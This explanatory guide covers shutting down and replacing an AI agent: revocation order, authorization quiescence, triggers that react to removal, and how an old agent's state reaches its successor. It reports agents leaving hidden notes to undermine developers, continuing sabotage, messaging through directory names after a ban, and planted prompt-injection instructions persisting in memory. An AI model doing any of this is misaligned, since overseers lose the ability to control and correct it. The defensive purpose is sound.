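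The deadline only works if the agent can't change the dates or the cleaning job. An agent told to keep a report running might extend the report's date without any bad intention. Neon tells agents not to complete a claim, but the real barrier is that a person has to sign in. Neon's other interface lets a program accept a transfer with the user's API key, so an agent that holds the key could claim its own work on the user's behalf.

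A company waiting for its own employees doesn't need deadlines as short as those of hosting companies, which pay to host strangers' projects. Suppose that on each working day there is a 40% chance that the right person responds to a claim request. About 22% (0.6³) of the wanted resources would still be unclaimed after three working days, and about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) after ten. A 72-hour deadline that starts on a Friday evening includes only one working day, so 60% would be lost. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable starting point, with a reminder halfway through and a message to the person's manager near the end.

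The cleaning job should archive what it stops, so that a late claimant can still get it back. Credentials should simply expire.

Resources that depend on each other need the same deletion date. If someone claims a dashboard but not its database, the dashboard will fail two weeks later for no obvious reason. Vercel avoids this by transferring attached databases along with the website. An operator can do the same by recording the group in the register and letting a person claim all of it at once.

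The company can also add the steps that the hosting services leave out. The claim form can require a review before it transfers anything. When the claimant confirms, the system can follow Neon's order by disabling the agent's access before changing the owner. The dashboard may be unavailable for a few minutes while a team member gives it a new password, so the company should warn the accountants.

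Deleting unclaimed work mainly saves the time people would spend sorting it at the reset. Suppose an agent creates 40 resources in a month and people want 12 of them. If sorting each unwanted resource takes half an hour, letting the other 28 expire saves 14 hours. The saving shrinks if people renew everything out of habit, so the renewal form should ask what the resource is for, and the team should review any resource renewed several times.

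Expiry dates work only where the operator controls the system. A token the agent created at an outside service, or a file it emailed to a supplier, will not be in the agent's area and probably won't be in the register. Some services let an administrator set a maximum lifetime for every token, which handles some of these cases. For the others, the operator still has to check each service's own list at the reset.

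## Shutting off the agent while the transferred work keeps running

The nightly report now has a human owner, a new run-as identity and three secrets that the agent never held. But the agent's old account, password and keys still work, and the operator has to shut them off without the accountants missing a report. For an ordinary reset, the operator should work in this order:

1. Stop new work. The operator stops the agent and takes away its right to create jobs, tokens and accounts. Otherwise the agent can add to the list in step 2 while the operator is still writing it.
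2. List what is in flight. The list covers running programs, queued jobs, retries, open database sessions and tasks that the agent passed to other agents, because all of these can act after the agent has stopped.
3. Start the replacement under its new identity. A test run will reveal a missing permission while the old account can still produce the report.
4. Block the old identity at every system it can reach. The database, the scheduler, the model service and the email service each refuse the agent's account, including any credentials the operator doesn't know about. Unlike a revocation, a block is easy to lift.
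5. Revoke. The operator permanently cancels the old password, keys and tokens, so that nobody can use them if someone later lifts a block by mistake.
6. Verify. A person or program other than the agent tries the old credentials and checks each system's logs.

For step 6, Qinghua Lu recommends a verifier whose records neither the agent nor the shutdown software can alter. The verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, and notes anything it couldn't determine.

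Step 1 should not depend on the agent framework's cancel function. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and found a setup in each where a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Typically the tool was running on a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach. The damage is limited to the action already under way, but that action may be a payment. When Khan instead paused a LangGraph run and resumed it, the framework repeated an action from the interrupted step, so a report resumed that way could send its emails twice.

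Step 2 has to cover things that can produce work later, such as schedules and other agents that received the old agent's output. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran workflows in which several agents pass results to one another, and raised an alert after a faulty result had already spread. Of the 76 harmful actions still preventable at that point, the agents had issued only one. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't started, so clearing the queue would have missed them.

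### Revoking too early or too late

Suppose the operator revokes the agent's database password at step 1, and the new account lacks permission for one of the report's two tables. The 02:00 run fails, the accountants find out at eight, and the quickest fix is to restore the agent's old login.

If a team revokes the agent's access too late, the agent can still change what the reviewer approved. A team that reviews the report on Monday and closes the agent's account on Thursday gives the agent three nights to do so. Keeping the approved code where the agent can't write protects the program, but the agent's account can still edit the figures the program reads.

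According to FDIC OIG's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*, a company that hosted data for US government agencies fired twin brothers during an online meeting on 18 February 2025, and the brothers deleted about 96 databases over the next several hours. An agent with a working password could do the same much faster.

The period while the old and new accounts overlap is safer if the operator withdrew the agent's editing rights before sorting its resources. The report only reads two tables, so it keeps running without those rights, but the agent's email and model keys remain a risk until step 4.

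Revoking the agent's access at once is sometimes worth interrupting a report. In the earlier estimates, a few days without a report like this cost the team about $200, while a hidden problem could do $50,000 of harm. Revoking at once is therefore cheaper if the chance of that harm during the overlap is above 0.4%. For an overlap of an hour or two with a well-behaved agent, the chance is probably well below that. If the agent has been acting strangely, the operator should block it immediately and repair the report afterwards.

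### What cancellation, process exit and revocation leave open

Work that an agent has handed off can continue after the operator cancels the agent's task, receives a confirmation, revokes its token and sees its process exit. In an example from *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026), an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider before it is shut down. Because the queue has already accepted the message, a worker on another machine can still pick it up after the shutdown and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

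| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted a request to cancel | The tool finishes anyway, or a task that it started continues |
| The process has ended | One program stopped on one machine | A queued job or schedule runs somewhere else |
| The issuer has revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | A second token made from the first still works, or a system completes a request it accepted earlier |

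Together, the three observations are not proof, because none of them covers work that has already moved to another system. Zhu and Wang note that two common protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to each other, treat cancellation as a request. That is reasonable, since a remote service may be past the point where it can stop.

A revocation can also fail to reach the systems that should enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

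- the issuer records the revocation;
- the sender queues a notice;
- the receiver acknowledges the notice;
- the receiver stores it;
- every gateway (a program that checks calls before passing them to a tool) enforces it;
- no forbidden action takes effect.

One test used two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the revocation never reached its four gateways, which let through all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in total. The result was identical in all 30 rounds and in a second run on separate machines.

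The 50% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because the experiment deliberately sent half the calls through the disconnected receiver. It does show that the login system can report success even when the revocation fails completely further down. In another test by Liu and colleagues, a working agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. With normal delivery, the gateways denied all 31 of its later calls. With the broken connection, they allowed 344 calls, and 145 changes to files and databases took effect. Verification therefore has to happen at the database or email service itself.

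In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a monitor that gives a coding agent temporary permissions and withdraws them when the reason for them ends. The monitor rejected all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, while an otherwise equivalent system that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten. These tests handled one request at a time. If requests overlap, the monitor has to check again just before each action takes effect, or a call approved a moment before the withdrawal will still go through.

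### Authorization quiescence

Zhu and Wang call the state the operator wants to reach "authorization quiescence." In this state, the old permission can no longer cause any new action, and the operator can account for everything it caused while the shutdown was spreading.

Zhu and Wang start from an authorization root, the original grant from which an agent's other permissions derive. For the finance team's agent, this is the team's decision to let it work on the accounts. Each grant has a version number, called an epoch. To shut the agent down, a central ledger retires the current epoch, and after that nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. Zhu and Wang call this the cut, and it corresponds to step 1.

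Permissions that the agent already passed on can still work after the cut. A queued job may hold one, and the email service may never check the ledger. Each system that can carry out an action therefore has to install its own fence (step 4), a rule that rejects any request relying on the retired version. Each system then reports what it accepted before its fence and what is still open, and a verifier combines the reports.

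The formal definition needs a little notation. Let a be the retired authorization, c the cut, p any system that can carry out a protected action and b(p) the fence at that system. Write x ≺ y for "x happened before y". The authorization is quiescent when four conditions hold:

1. c ≺ b(p) for every system p. Each system installs its fence in response to this particular cut.
2. k ≺ b(p) for every action k that p accepted under a and that was still open at the cut or arrived after it. The system also issues a receipt for each such action.
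3. Every carrier has either ended, closed with its effects accounted for, or moved to a different valid authorization. A carrier is anything that can hold or pass on authority, such as a token, a queued job or a schedule.
4. S = T = R. Here T is the set of handoffs between systems that the cut recorded, S is the set that the senders report, and R is the set for which the receivers report a final outcome.

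Condition 2 compares events only within a single system's log, because the clocks of two systems may disagree. An email satisfies the condition if the email service accepted it before the service's fence and can produce a record of it, even if the cut came first. An email accepted after the fence violates the condition, and later documentation cannot fix that.

Condition 4 catches jobs in transit, which separate checks of each service can miss. For example, the scheduler may correctly report that it has nothing to send, then send a job to the email service just after that service has correctly reported that it has nothing waiting. The verifier matches each handoff by its identity, because a missing job and a duplicated one would cancel out in a comparison of totals.

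### Three verdicts

The verifier returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means all the conditions hold. "Not quiescent" means the verifier found something specific that is still live or unaccounted for, such as a queued job that still carries the old authorization. "Indeterminate" means the evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because one system hasn't reported whether its fence is in place.

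The operator may treat the old authorization as finished only if the verifier's answer is "quiescent". If the verifier finds a live job, the answer is "not quiescent", even if a report from another system is missing. Waiting doesn't change the answer without new evidence, so an operator who has heard nothing from the email company for a week still has an indeterminate result.

The difference between the two negative answers is practical. "Not quiescent" tells the operator what to close, and "indeterminate" tells them whom to ask.

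### Rebind

Some work already running should continue, because people want it and have a valid reason of their own to run it. Suppose a shared program exports figures for both the agent and an accountant. If the operator shuts down everything that uses the agent's authorization, the accountant loses the export, but the program may keep using that authorization if the operator leaves it alone.

Zhu and Wang solve this with a rebind, which moves the work to an authorization that doesn't include the retired one. For each piece of work x, the system keeps a list Σ(x) of the smallest sets of authorizations that would each be enough. If A is the agent's authorization and B is the accountant's, then Σ(x) = {{A}, {B}} means either one is enough, and the work can move to {B}. If Σ(x) = {{A, B}}, the work needs both, so retiring A ends it.

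A rebind to a new set W is allowed only under these conditions:

- W is in Σ(x), so it is sufficient by itself.
- W doesn't contain the retired authorization.
- Every authorization in W is current. An old version of B won't do.
- The remaining operation stays the same, and so do the effects it may have.

The system decides authorization again, switches the work over in one indivisible step and issues a single-use receipt. The receipt links the work, the old and new authorizations and the operation, so nobody can use it to justify a different job. Tasks that the work has already started don't switch automatically, so each must be rebound to the new authorization separately or included in the same step. Because the operation stays the same, anything the agent wrote into it also stays, so a reviewer should approve it before the switch.

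A company's scheduler may have no command for transferring a queued job to a new identity. The operator can approximate one by putting the job on hold, submitting an identical job under the new identity, deleting the held one and recording both job numbers. Holding the old job first prevents both copies from running.

Agents that receive authority from more than one source may be common. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) found at least one such agent in 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input built with LangGraph. In their tests, a rule that cut off everything below a withdrawn permission would have shut out a shared agent in 320 cases where the agent still had another valid permission.

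*VERA* also describes how an operator can shut off too little. Suppose an exporting program has permission from two of the agent's accounts, and the operator withdraws both. If the operator assesses each withdrawal separately, the program seems each time to still have permission from the other account, so it keeps running. The operator therefore has to remove all the old permissions together and then check what is still authorised.

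### Tests and limits of the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 scenarios, and all 17 produced the outcome they had registered. The most informative scenarios compared ways of stopping a worker that had already scheduled an action. With a cancellation alone, the system accepted the late action in both runs, although the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. With a cut but no fence, the system accepted the action in the only run. With both a cut and a fence, it rejected the action in both runs. It also rejected the action after a restart, and when the request came from a process that had loaded its data before the cut.

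They also wrote a checking program that shares no code with the main one, and it agreed with all 17 results. They then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so the altered records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

These results show that the implementation follows its design. The tests used a ledger stored in a file and contacted no outside service, so they don't show whether a real scheduler or email company would supply the evidence the protocol needs. Zhu and Wang don't claim that any existing service does. The paper is more useful to most operators for now as a list of questions than as software to install.

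The protocol can't produce a positive result for a system that nobody can query, fence or wait out. Suppose a supplier's website accepted an order from the agent and offers no list of pending orders. The operator can't tell from the remaining evidence whether the supplier has finished with the order or might ship something next week, so the result stays indeterminate. The operator can still contain the risk, for example by asking the supplier for written confirmation or closing the customer account.

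A positive result also depends on a complete list of the systems the agent could reach, and on a trustworthy ledger, fences and signing keys. If the operator left a file-sharing service off the list, the certificate of quiescence doesn't cover it. Quiescence doesn't undo earlier actions or erase information that the agent copied elsewhere, and other authorizations may keep the same programs running.

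### A timeline for the nightly report

The finance team's report runs at 02:00, and the accountants read it at 08:00. The operator starts on Monday morning, which leaves 16 hours between shutting off the agent and the next run. All the times are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:30 | The operator searches for programs that react to the agent's removal and finds none | None yet |
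| 09:50 | The agent queues a copy of the report for the auditor, to go out at 12:00 | None yet |
| 10:00 | The operator stops the agent and takes away its right to create anything (the cut) | Not quiescent |
| 10:10 | The operator lists the auditor's copy, an open database session and two email retries | Not quiescent |
| 10:30 | The report runs under its new identity as a test, and the totals match last night's | Not quiescent |
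| 10:40 | The first retry sends an email with the old key | Not quiescent |
| 11:00 | The team moves the auditor's copy to the new identity | Not quiescent |
| 11:10 | The operator blocks the old identity at all four systems and closes the database session | Indeterminate |
| 11:20 | The second retry tries the old key, and the email service rejects it | Indeterminate |
| 11:30 | The operator revokes the old password and keys and deletes the account that the agent invited | Indeterminate |
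| 12:00 | The auditor's copy goes out under the new identity | Indeterminate |
| Tuesday 02:00 | The nightly report runs under the new identity | Indeterminate |
| Tuesday 09:30 | The email company confirms that it holds no scheduled messages from the old key, and the operator finishes checking the logs | Quiescent |

The job that emails the auditor's copy was already in the queue when the operator shut off the agent. It had read its figures from the database when the agent created it, so the email key was all it needed at noon. If the operator had only cancelled the agent's task, ended its process and revoked the database password, the email would still have gone out under the agent's identity. Revoking every key at 10:00 would have left the auditor with nothing.

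At 11:00, a colleague reads the message and checks the recipient. The head of finance confirms requesting the copy, so the job is still needed without the agent. The operator then holds the job and resubmits it unchanged under the new identity. If nobody had requested the copy, the operator would delete the job.

The email at 10:40 went out after the cut but before the block. The result can still be quiescent, but the operator has to find the email in the email service's log and confirm what it contained. The rejected attempt at 11:20 is good evidence that the block works. The operator also has to end the open database session by hand, because Postgres doesn't disconnect a role when the role loses the right to log in.

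The verdict stays indeterminate overnight because the email service doesn't show customers which messages it has accepted for later delivery. This doesn't delay the report, but the operator can't yet record the shutdown as complete. If the email company never replied, the operator could look up how far ahead the service lets customers schedule messages and wait for that period to pass.

The morning start gives the team time to fix problems. If the 10:30 test had failed, they would have had until 02:00 to add the missing permission while the old account was still available. Starting at 17:00 would leave nine hours, most of them with nobody in the office. For a quarterly report, the best time is just after a run, but the verification then has to include a full test run because the next real one is three months away.

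### Work that reacts to its maker's removal

The order of steps is based on the assumption that removing the agent's access has no other effect, but a program can watch for the removal and act on it.

The clearest case is that of Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities. He wrote code that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory" (Microsoft's system for managing company accounts). The code ran on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. Lu's sabotage cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. In August 2025,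 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

The government's two press releases differ on when Davis Lu's code ran. The national release says it ran when the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, says it ran when the company dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Both say his employment ended in October 2019, which fits the national version better. Neither names the employer, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) reports that Cleveland.com identified it as Eaton, a power management company.

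Malware now uses the same idea against people who respond to break-ins. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes a worm that spread in August through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It steals credentials and installs a small program that tries the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejects the token, the program runs a command the attacker supplied and can change remotely, so nobody can know in advance what it will do. Akamai describes another worm that wipes the victim's home directory as soon as someone revokes the token.

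People wrote all of these triggers deliberately, but an agent could create a similar problem while trying to be helpful. For example, it might write a script that creates a new login whenever the report's old one fails, so that the accountants never miss a report. The operator would block the account at 11:10, and the script would create another a minute later. A test that the old credentials had stopped working would still pass. The verifier should therefore also compare the list of accounts with the one from before the block, and do so again after the next scheduled run.

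Qinghua Lu recommends disabling such triggers before stopping the agent. Lu's example is a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. In the finance team's timeline, the 09:30 search serves this purpose. Lu's rule is that a trusted replacement takes over first, but in the timeline the report's test run comes half an hour after the agent stops. That is acceptable for a report that runs once a day, but a payment service that people use all day would need its replacement running before 10:00.

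To find triggers, the reviewer searches the code for the agent's account name, for checks on whether a token or login still works, and for timers that expect a regular signal. The search should include startup programs on the agent's machine. The worm's program was named "GitHub Token Validity Monitor", which a hurried reviewer might well mistake for a normal tool. Rebuilding a resource from the human request gets rid of triggers in the old code only if the team also shuts down the old copy.

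If the operator suspects a hostile trigger, Marinho advises disconnecting the machine from the network without turning it off, copying the evidence, removing the watching program and only then revoking the credentials. Disconnecting is safe against this worm because its program reacts to a rejection from GitHub, and a disconnected machine receives no answer. The operator should copy the evidence promptly, since the program deletes itself after 24 hours. Marinho also recommends rebuilding any machine that ran the malware instead of cleaning it.

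Disconnecting the agent's machine could set off the program in Qinghua Lu's example if that program runs on a different machine and acts when the agent's signal stops. Disconnecting or freezing the agent's machine can hold back programs on it, but the operator also has to consider where else a trigger might run and disable schedules and scripts there before the signal stops.

An operator can't always finish this search before acting, because an agent that is deleting data has to be stopped at once. Operators can prepare for this by keeping a tested backup outside the agent's reach, which limits what a trigger can destroy, and by using a scheduler that the agent can't edit, which leaves it fewer places to hide a trigger. In less urgent cases, the operator can block the old account for ten minutes at a quiet hour, watch the other systems for anything unexpected, and lift the block if something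 breaks.

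## Whether the handover passes the old agent's state to the next one

Suppose the finance team starts a new agent to maintain the dashboard and the report. The new agent has an empty memory and its own account, but it will work on things the old agent made, and it may well run on the same model. Anything in the dashboard or the report that can influence the new agent is a continuity channel that the reset left open.

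A handover can't close every channel without stopping the work, because an agent affects the future through the same channels it works through. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, asked a commercial coding agent to list its tools in one session and sorted their effects into ten kinds. Six kinds outlast a reset, including changes to a code repository, messages to people and scheduled future sessions. Taking away the agent's network tools would close none of the six. The inventory covers a single session, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions, so another setup would give different counts.

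Influence from the old agent can reach the successor by five routes:

- credentials that still work;
- a scheduled job that sends a model a prompt the old agent wrote;
- text that the successor reads while maintaining a resource;
- work that only the old agent could maintain, so that the team restores its memory;
- a person who passes its notes on.

### Credentials and scheduled prompts

Blocking and then revoking the old identity in every system closes the credential route, except for keys that the operator doesn't know about. A fresh agent may find such a key in an old settings file and use it without prompting from its predecessor, much as the agent in the PocketOS case used a token it came across. The team can also reopen the route if it runs the successor under the old account because that account's permissions already work. The successor would then have the old agent's mailbox and shared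 folders, including any notes in them.

A scheduled job that calls a model is in effect a very short-lived successor, since each run starts a model with no memory and a prompt to follow. Takashita identifies the scheduler as the only channel that wakes the agent later with a message it wrote to itself. A clean rebind doesn't stop the old agent's prompt from reaching a model, because it keeps the operation exactly as the agent wrote it. The nightly report could have a new owner, new secrets and a verdict of "quiescent" and still send the old agent's wording to a model at 02:00. Rewriting the prompt from the human request prevents this, and the finance team has already done so.

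The job may still add text to the prompt at each run. For example, it might include the previous night's report so the model can write a paragraph on what has changed. The first report under the new prompt would then draw on the last one written under the old prompt, and a mistaken assumption could pass from report to report for weeks after everyone has stopped looking at the prompt. The team can prevent this by having a person write the "previous" report for the first run.

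### Text that a successor reads

An agent asked to fix a dashboard starts by reading the project. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for managing what agents read, and argues that the project determines most of that reading, whatever the task. The successor will therefore see much of what its predecessor wrote, even if the team asks it for something unrelated.

Which files load automatically depends on the agent program. Zhang and colleagues gave the same rules to Claude Code under two file names. It followed them in 32 of 36 runs when the file was called CLAUDE.md and in 14 of 36 when it was called AGENTS.md, which the program doesn't load. In some of those 14 runs the model would probably have done the same thing without any rules. An instruction file that the current agent ignores may become active when the team switches programs, so the fact that nothing reads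 it now isn't a good reason to leave it in place.

The review before acceptance catches most of this text, and a rebuild that leaves out the old instruction files and comments removes it. Reviewers are less likely to check resource names. When OpenAI stopped its agents from posting messages to one another in July 2026, the agents created directories and used their names as messages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

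The old agent's design choices also remain in the resource. If its code leaves refunds out of the monthly total, the successor will probably leave them out of the next report it builds. A reviewer searching for hidden instructions would see nothing wrong with that code, though an accountant might.

### Work that only the old agent could maintain

Sometimes nobody can change a resource safely without knowing why it works as it does. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes this problem for coding agents without memory. Such an agent can see what a project contains but not why it has that structure, so it may file things inconsistently or add duplicates. The paper proposes that the agent keep a log of its organisational decisions and the reasons for them, adding a few lines per session. The log would also help a human owner, but a successor agent that reads it takes over the old agent's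 reasons.

Notes an agent writes for its replacement can be poor, especially after a long job. In an experiment in *The Agent Board* (2026), an agent moved database tables one at a time, discovered a setting it had to keep using, started a job lasting hours and left a note for a reader who couldn't see its conversation. An agent resuming from the note then had to state four facts. It got all four right in 20 of 20 runs when the plan had 10 tables, 15 of 20 when it had 50, and 1 of 20 when it had 200. In 17 of the 19 failures at 200 tables, only the number of tables already moved was missing.

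Somebody could probably count the moved tables in a real database, so the operator should take such facts from the systems. For anything the systems don't record, the operator can ask the agent specific questions before shutting it off, and a person should check the answers.

If the notes are inadequate, the team will want to restore the old agent's memory. That would probably work, since prepared project memory raised the share of coding tasks solved from 44.4% to 64.6% in a study by Zhang and colleagues. Restoring the whole conversation is riskiest, because it passes on the old agent's direction as well as the facts.

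In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. The newer models all kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps, but several drifted when they took over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted and whose record they could see. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

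Results for some later models are better. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models a work history in which another model had already begun to sabotage a research project. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. Even a few per cent is a high rate when a company is resetting an agent because it misbehaved.

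Rebuilding the resource from the human request keeps it from passing the old agent's state to the next one, provided nobody needs the old design to understand the new one. Before the reset, the team can test whether the resource is ready for handover by asking a colleague to make one small change, such as adding a column to the dashboard, without the old agent's help. If the colleague can't do it, the resource isn't ready. Some reasons for the design will still be missing after the reset because nobody wrote them down, and the team may have to work them out again.

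### Notes that people carry across

An accountant might save the old agent's explanation of the month-end procedure and paste it into the successor's first conversation to avoid half an hour of typing. This is an everyday example of what a reader raised in a comment under Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, when they asked whether people could serve as a kind of long-term memory between prompts.

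Text that a person pastes in also reaches the next agent with the authority of a user's message. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in their standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instructions in every run, but many of the other models often followed the message.

No technical step in the handover can stop people from passing the old agent's state to the new one. Keeping the old notes in an archive that no agent can read helps only if people know that pasting from it defeats the purpose. A better rule is to have the new owner explain the procedure in their own words, because they then have to decide whether they agree with it. People will still remember what they learned from the old agent, such as its way of grouping suppliers. This is ordinary working knowledge, and a reset shouldn't try to remove it.

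### What happens after an outsider plants an instruction

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CarryoverBench, a set of 101 attack tasks in everyday settings such as email, banking and code review. In each task, an outsider gets one instruction in front of an agent, for example inside an email, and then does nothing more. In 35 tasks, any harm comes in the same session. In 30, the outsider wants the agent to add the instruction to a list of scheduled tasks that it rereads whenever a timer wakes it. In the other 36, the outsider wants the agent to add the instruction to its memory file, which loads at the start of every session.

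For the 66 tasks that can outlast a session, Xu and colleagues started five fresh sessions in a row and counted harmful actions in each. The table gives the number of successful attacks on each of five models, out of 30 schedule attacks and 36 memory attacks.

| Model | Schedule: planted | Acted on in session 1 | Acted on in session 5 | Memory: planted | Acted on in session 1 | Acted on in session 5 |
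|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

The figures didn't decline steadily, and any that fell between the first session and the fifth fell by one or two attacks. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the stored file didn't change, every session began with the same request, and Xu and colleagues set the models to minimise randomness. The result shows that planted text doesn't fade by itself, but five near-identical sessions can't show what happens over a hundred varied ones.

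The models differed most in how often they let the instruction into their files. By the time of a reset, the instruction is either in the files or not, so the important figure for a successor is how often it acts on text already there. Four of the five models acted at least once on about two-thirds or more of the planted memory entries, while GLM-5 acted on 44%. All five acted on more than 80% of the planted schedule entries. GLM-5 never identified an entry as suspicious, but it asked for a user's confirmation before sending data to an unfamiliar address and skipped the step if none came. The same caution made it less useful on ordinary tasks.

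Warnings did little at this stage. Xu and colleagues told three of the models at the start of each session that they could inspect and edit the stored files and should challenge anything suspicious. The agents didn't delete or change any entries in the five sessions. Labelling the files as untrusted reduced the planting of instructions, but it affected instructions already in place in only one of six combinations of model and channel, and Xu and colleagues attributed that effect to noise.

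The choice of agent program mattered more. In Hermes, a different open-source program, the memory attacks' success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3 and from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hermes's built-in scanner recognised none of the 89 attack files. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' own caution, which showed more clearly when they had more tools to choose from.

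The memory figures are an upper bound for a handover, because each session's request was on the same topic as the planted entry and most real requests would be unrelated to it. The schedule figures don't have this problem, since a timer starts those sessions whatever the user is doing.

### An old agent's own goals and habits

CarryoverBench tests text that outsiders planted, and an agent's own aims could carry over differently. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), found an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself to undermine its developers. The notes would probably not have worked, and in most of the tests Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal no matter what.

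Das and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They prompted one agent with an undesirable goal but did not give it the tools or permissions to pursue it. They then started an ordinary agent with the same memory, an unrelated task and the missing tools. The ordinary agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated it outright, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent valued. Without either prompt, neither agent ever pursued the goal, so the study provides no evidence that current models write such goals down unprompted.

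In a variation close to a handover, Das and colleagues removed the memory and let only ordinary files pass from one agent to the next. Across the combinations of model and scenario they compared, the goal got through in 11% of runs, down from 71%. The first agent still wrote the goal into a file in 74% of sessions, sometimes under a name like "handover.md", but the next agent usually didn't open it. But a successor whose job is to maintain those files would open more of them, so 11% may be too low for the finance team's situation.

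Checking the notes helped less than deleting them. An auditing model that checked each note before it entered the memory cut the overall rate from 58% to 27%. It worked better on openly harmful goals (48% to 14%) than on goals that merely went against what the user wanted (68% to 40%), because notes about the second kind can look like ordinary policies. A human reviewer may have the same difficulty with a line such as "round small supplier differences to zero".

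Das and colleagues also ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight cases, those sessions filled the memory with other notes, and the goal survived at nearly full strength in five of them. In one of the other three, an agent in the eleventh session added a warning that the entry was malicious, and later agents stopped following it. Changing the model isn't a reliable defence either, because in half of the pairs tested, a different model was at least as likely to act on the note as the model that wrote it.

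An agent's habits can also survive a reset without anyone planting them. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. Every hour, the agent's context and the island reset, and only a folder of the agent's own files carried over. One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 successive sessions, each time choosing one that wasn't yet on its list of earlier figures.

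Cloos and colleagues then compared these agents with otherwise identical agents that had empty memory files. When the task was to carry objects to the island's highest point, the experienced agents placed 10.3 objects on average and the new ones 3.5. Deleting every mention of one building technique from an agent's files cut the number of towers it built from six to two but left its scores on three other tasks unchanged. Deleting a false belief about stacking blocks from another agent's files improved that agent's score. Written notes can therefore carry both skills and mistakes, and someone who knows what to look for can remove either without losing the other. These agents were told to keep and use notes, so a dashboard's code probably affects its next maintainer much less.

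### How much gets through a kept resource

On a strict view, handing over anything the old agent wrote passes its state to the next one. Redwood Research counts shared codebases and chat workspaces as long-term memory, because later agents read what earlier ones put there. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that a recovery has to cover every place where stored influence could become active again, because an attacker needs only one working path. The survey found little evidence on whether operators can clean up everything derived from a bad entry.

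A resource with no free text can still carry a message. A column that allows only four values can carry two bits per row, so 1,000 rows could hold 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters. The old agent would have to hide the message on purpose, and the successor would have to think to look for it. Redwood suspects that agents may find it easy to hide goals in readable text, but it calls the whole risk speculative and knows of no clear example.

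The case for keeping resources is that they can pass on much less of the old agent's state than its memory could. A person chose the resource, a colleague reviewed it, and it no longer has the agent's access. Much of a model's disposition also lies in its weights, the numbers set by training, which a reset doesn't change. The thirteen island agents shared no memory, yet activities such as stacking towers, laying out patterns and inventing sports recurred among them. When Cloos and colleagues put three Claude models on the same island, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on the study's measures of play as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

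The point about weights isn't always a reason to keep the resource. If the old agent misbehaved because of the model itself, a successor on the same model will have the same fault. Deleting the dashboard would cost the team about $5,700, by the earlier estimate, and wouldn't fix the fault, so the sensible response is to change the model. If the fault came from the agent's memory or files, the same model may be fine, and the main worry is the text that the team kept. An operator often won't know which of these caused the misbehaviour.

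The strict view is right that a handover leaves a channel open, but the size of that channel depends on the resource. It is wide for a prompt that a model follows every night and hardly matters for a table of supplier payments that only accountants read. Deleting the table too would lose the payment records for very little extra safety, so the operator should decide based on which models will read a resource and what those models can do.

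### Narrowing the routes

The most effective remedy is to keep the next agent away from the resource. The dashboard may need changes only a few times a year. A person can make them, or give an agent access to the code for one afternoon and then revoke it.

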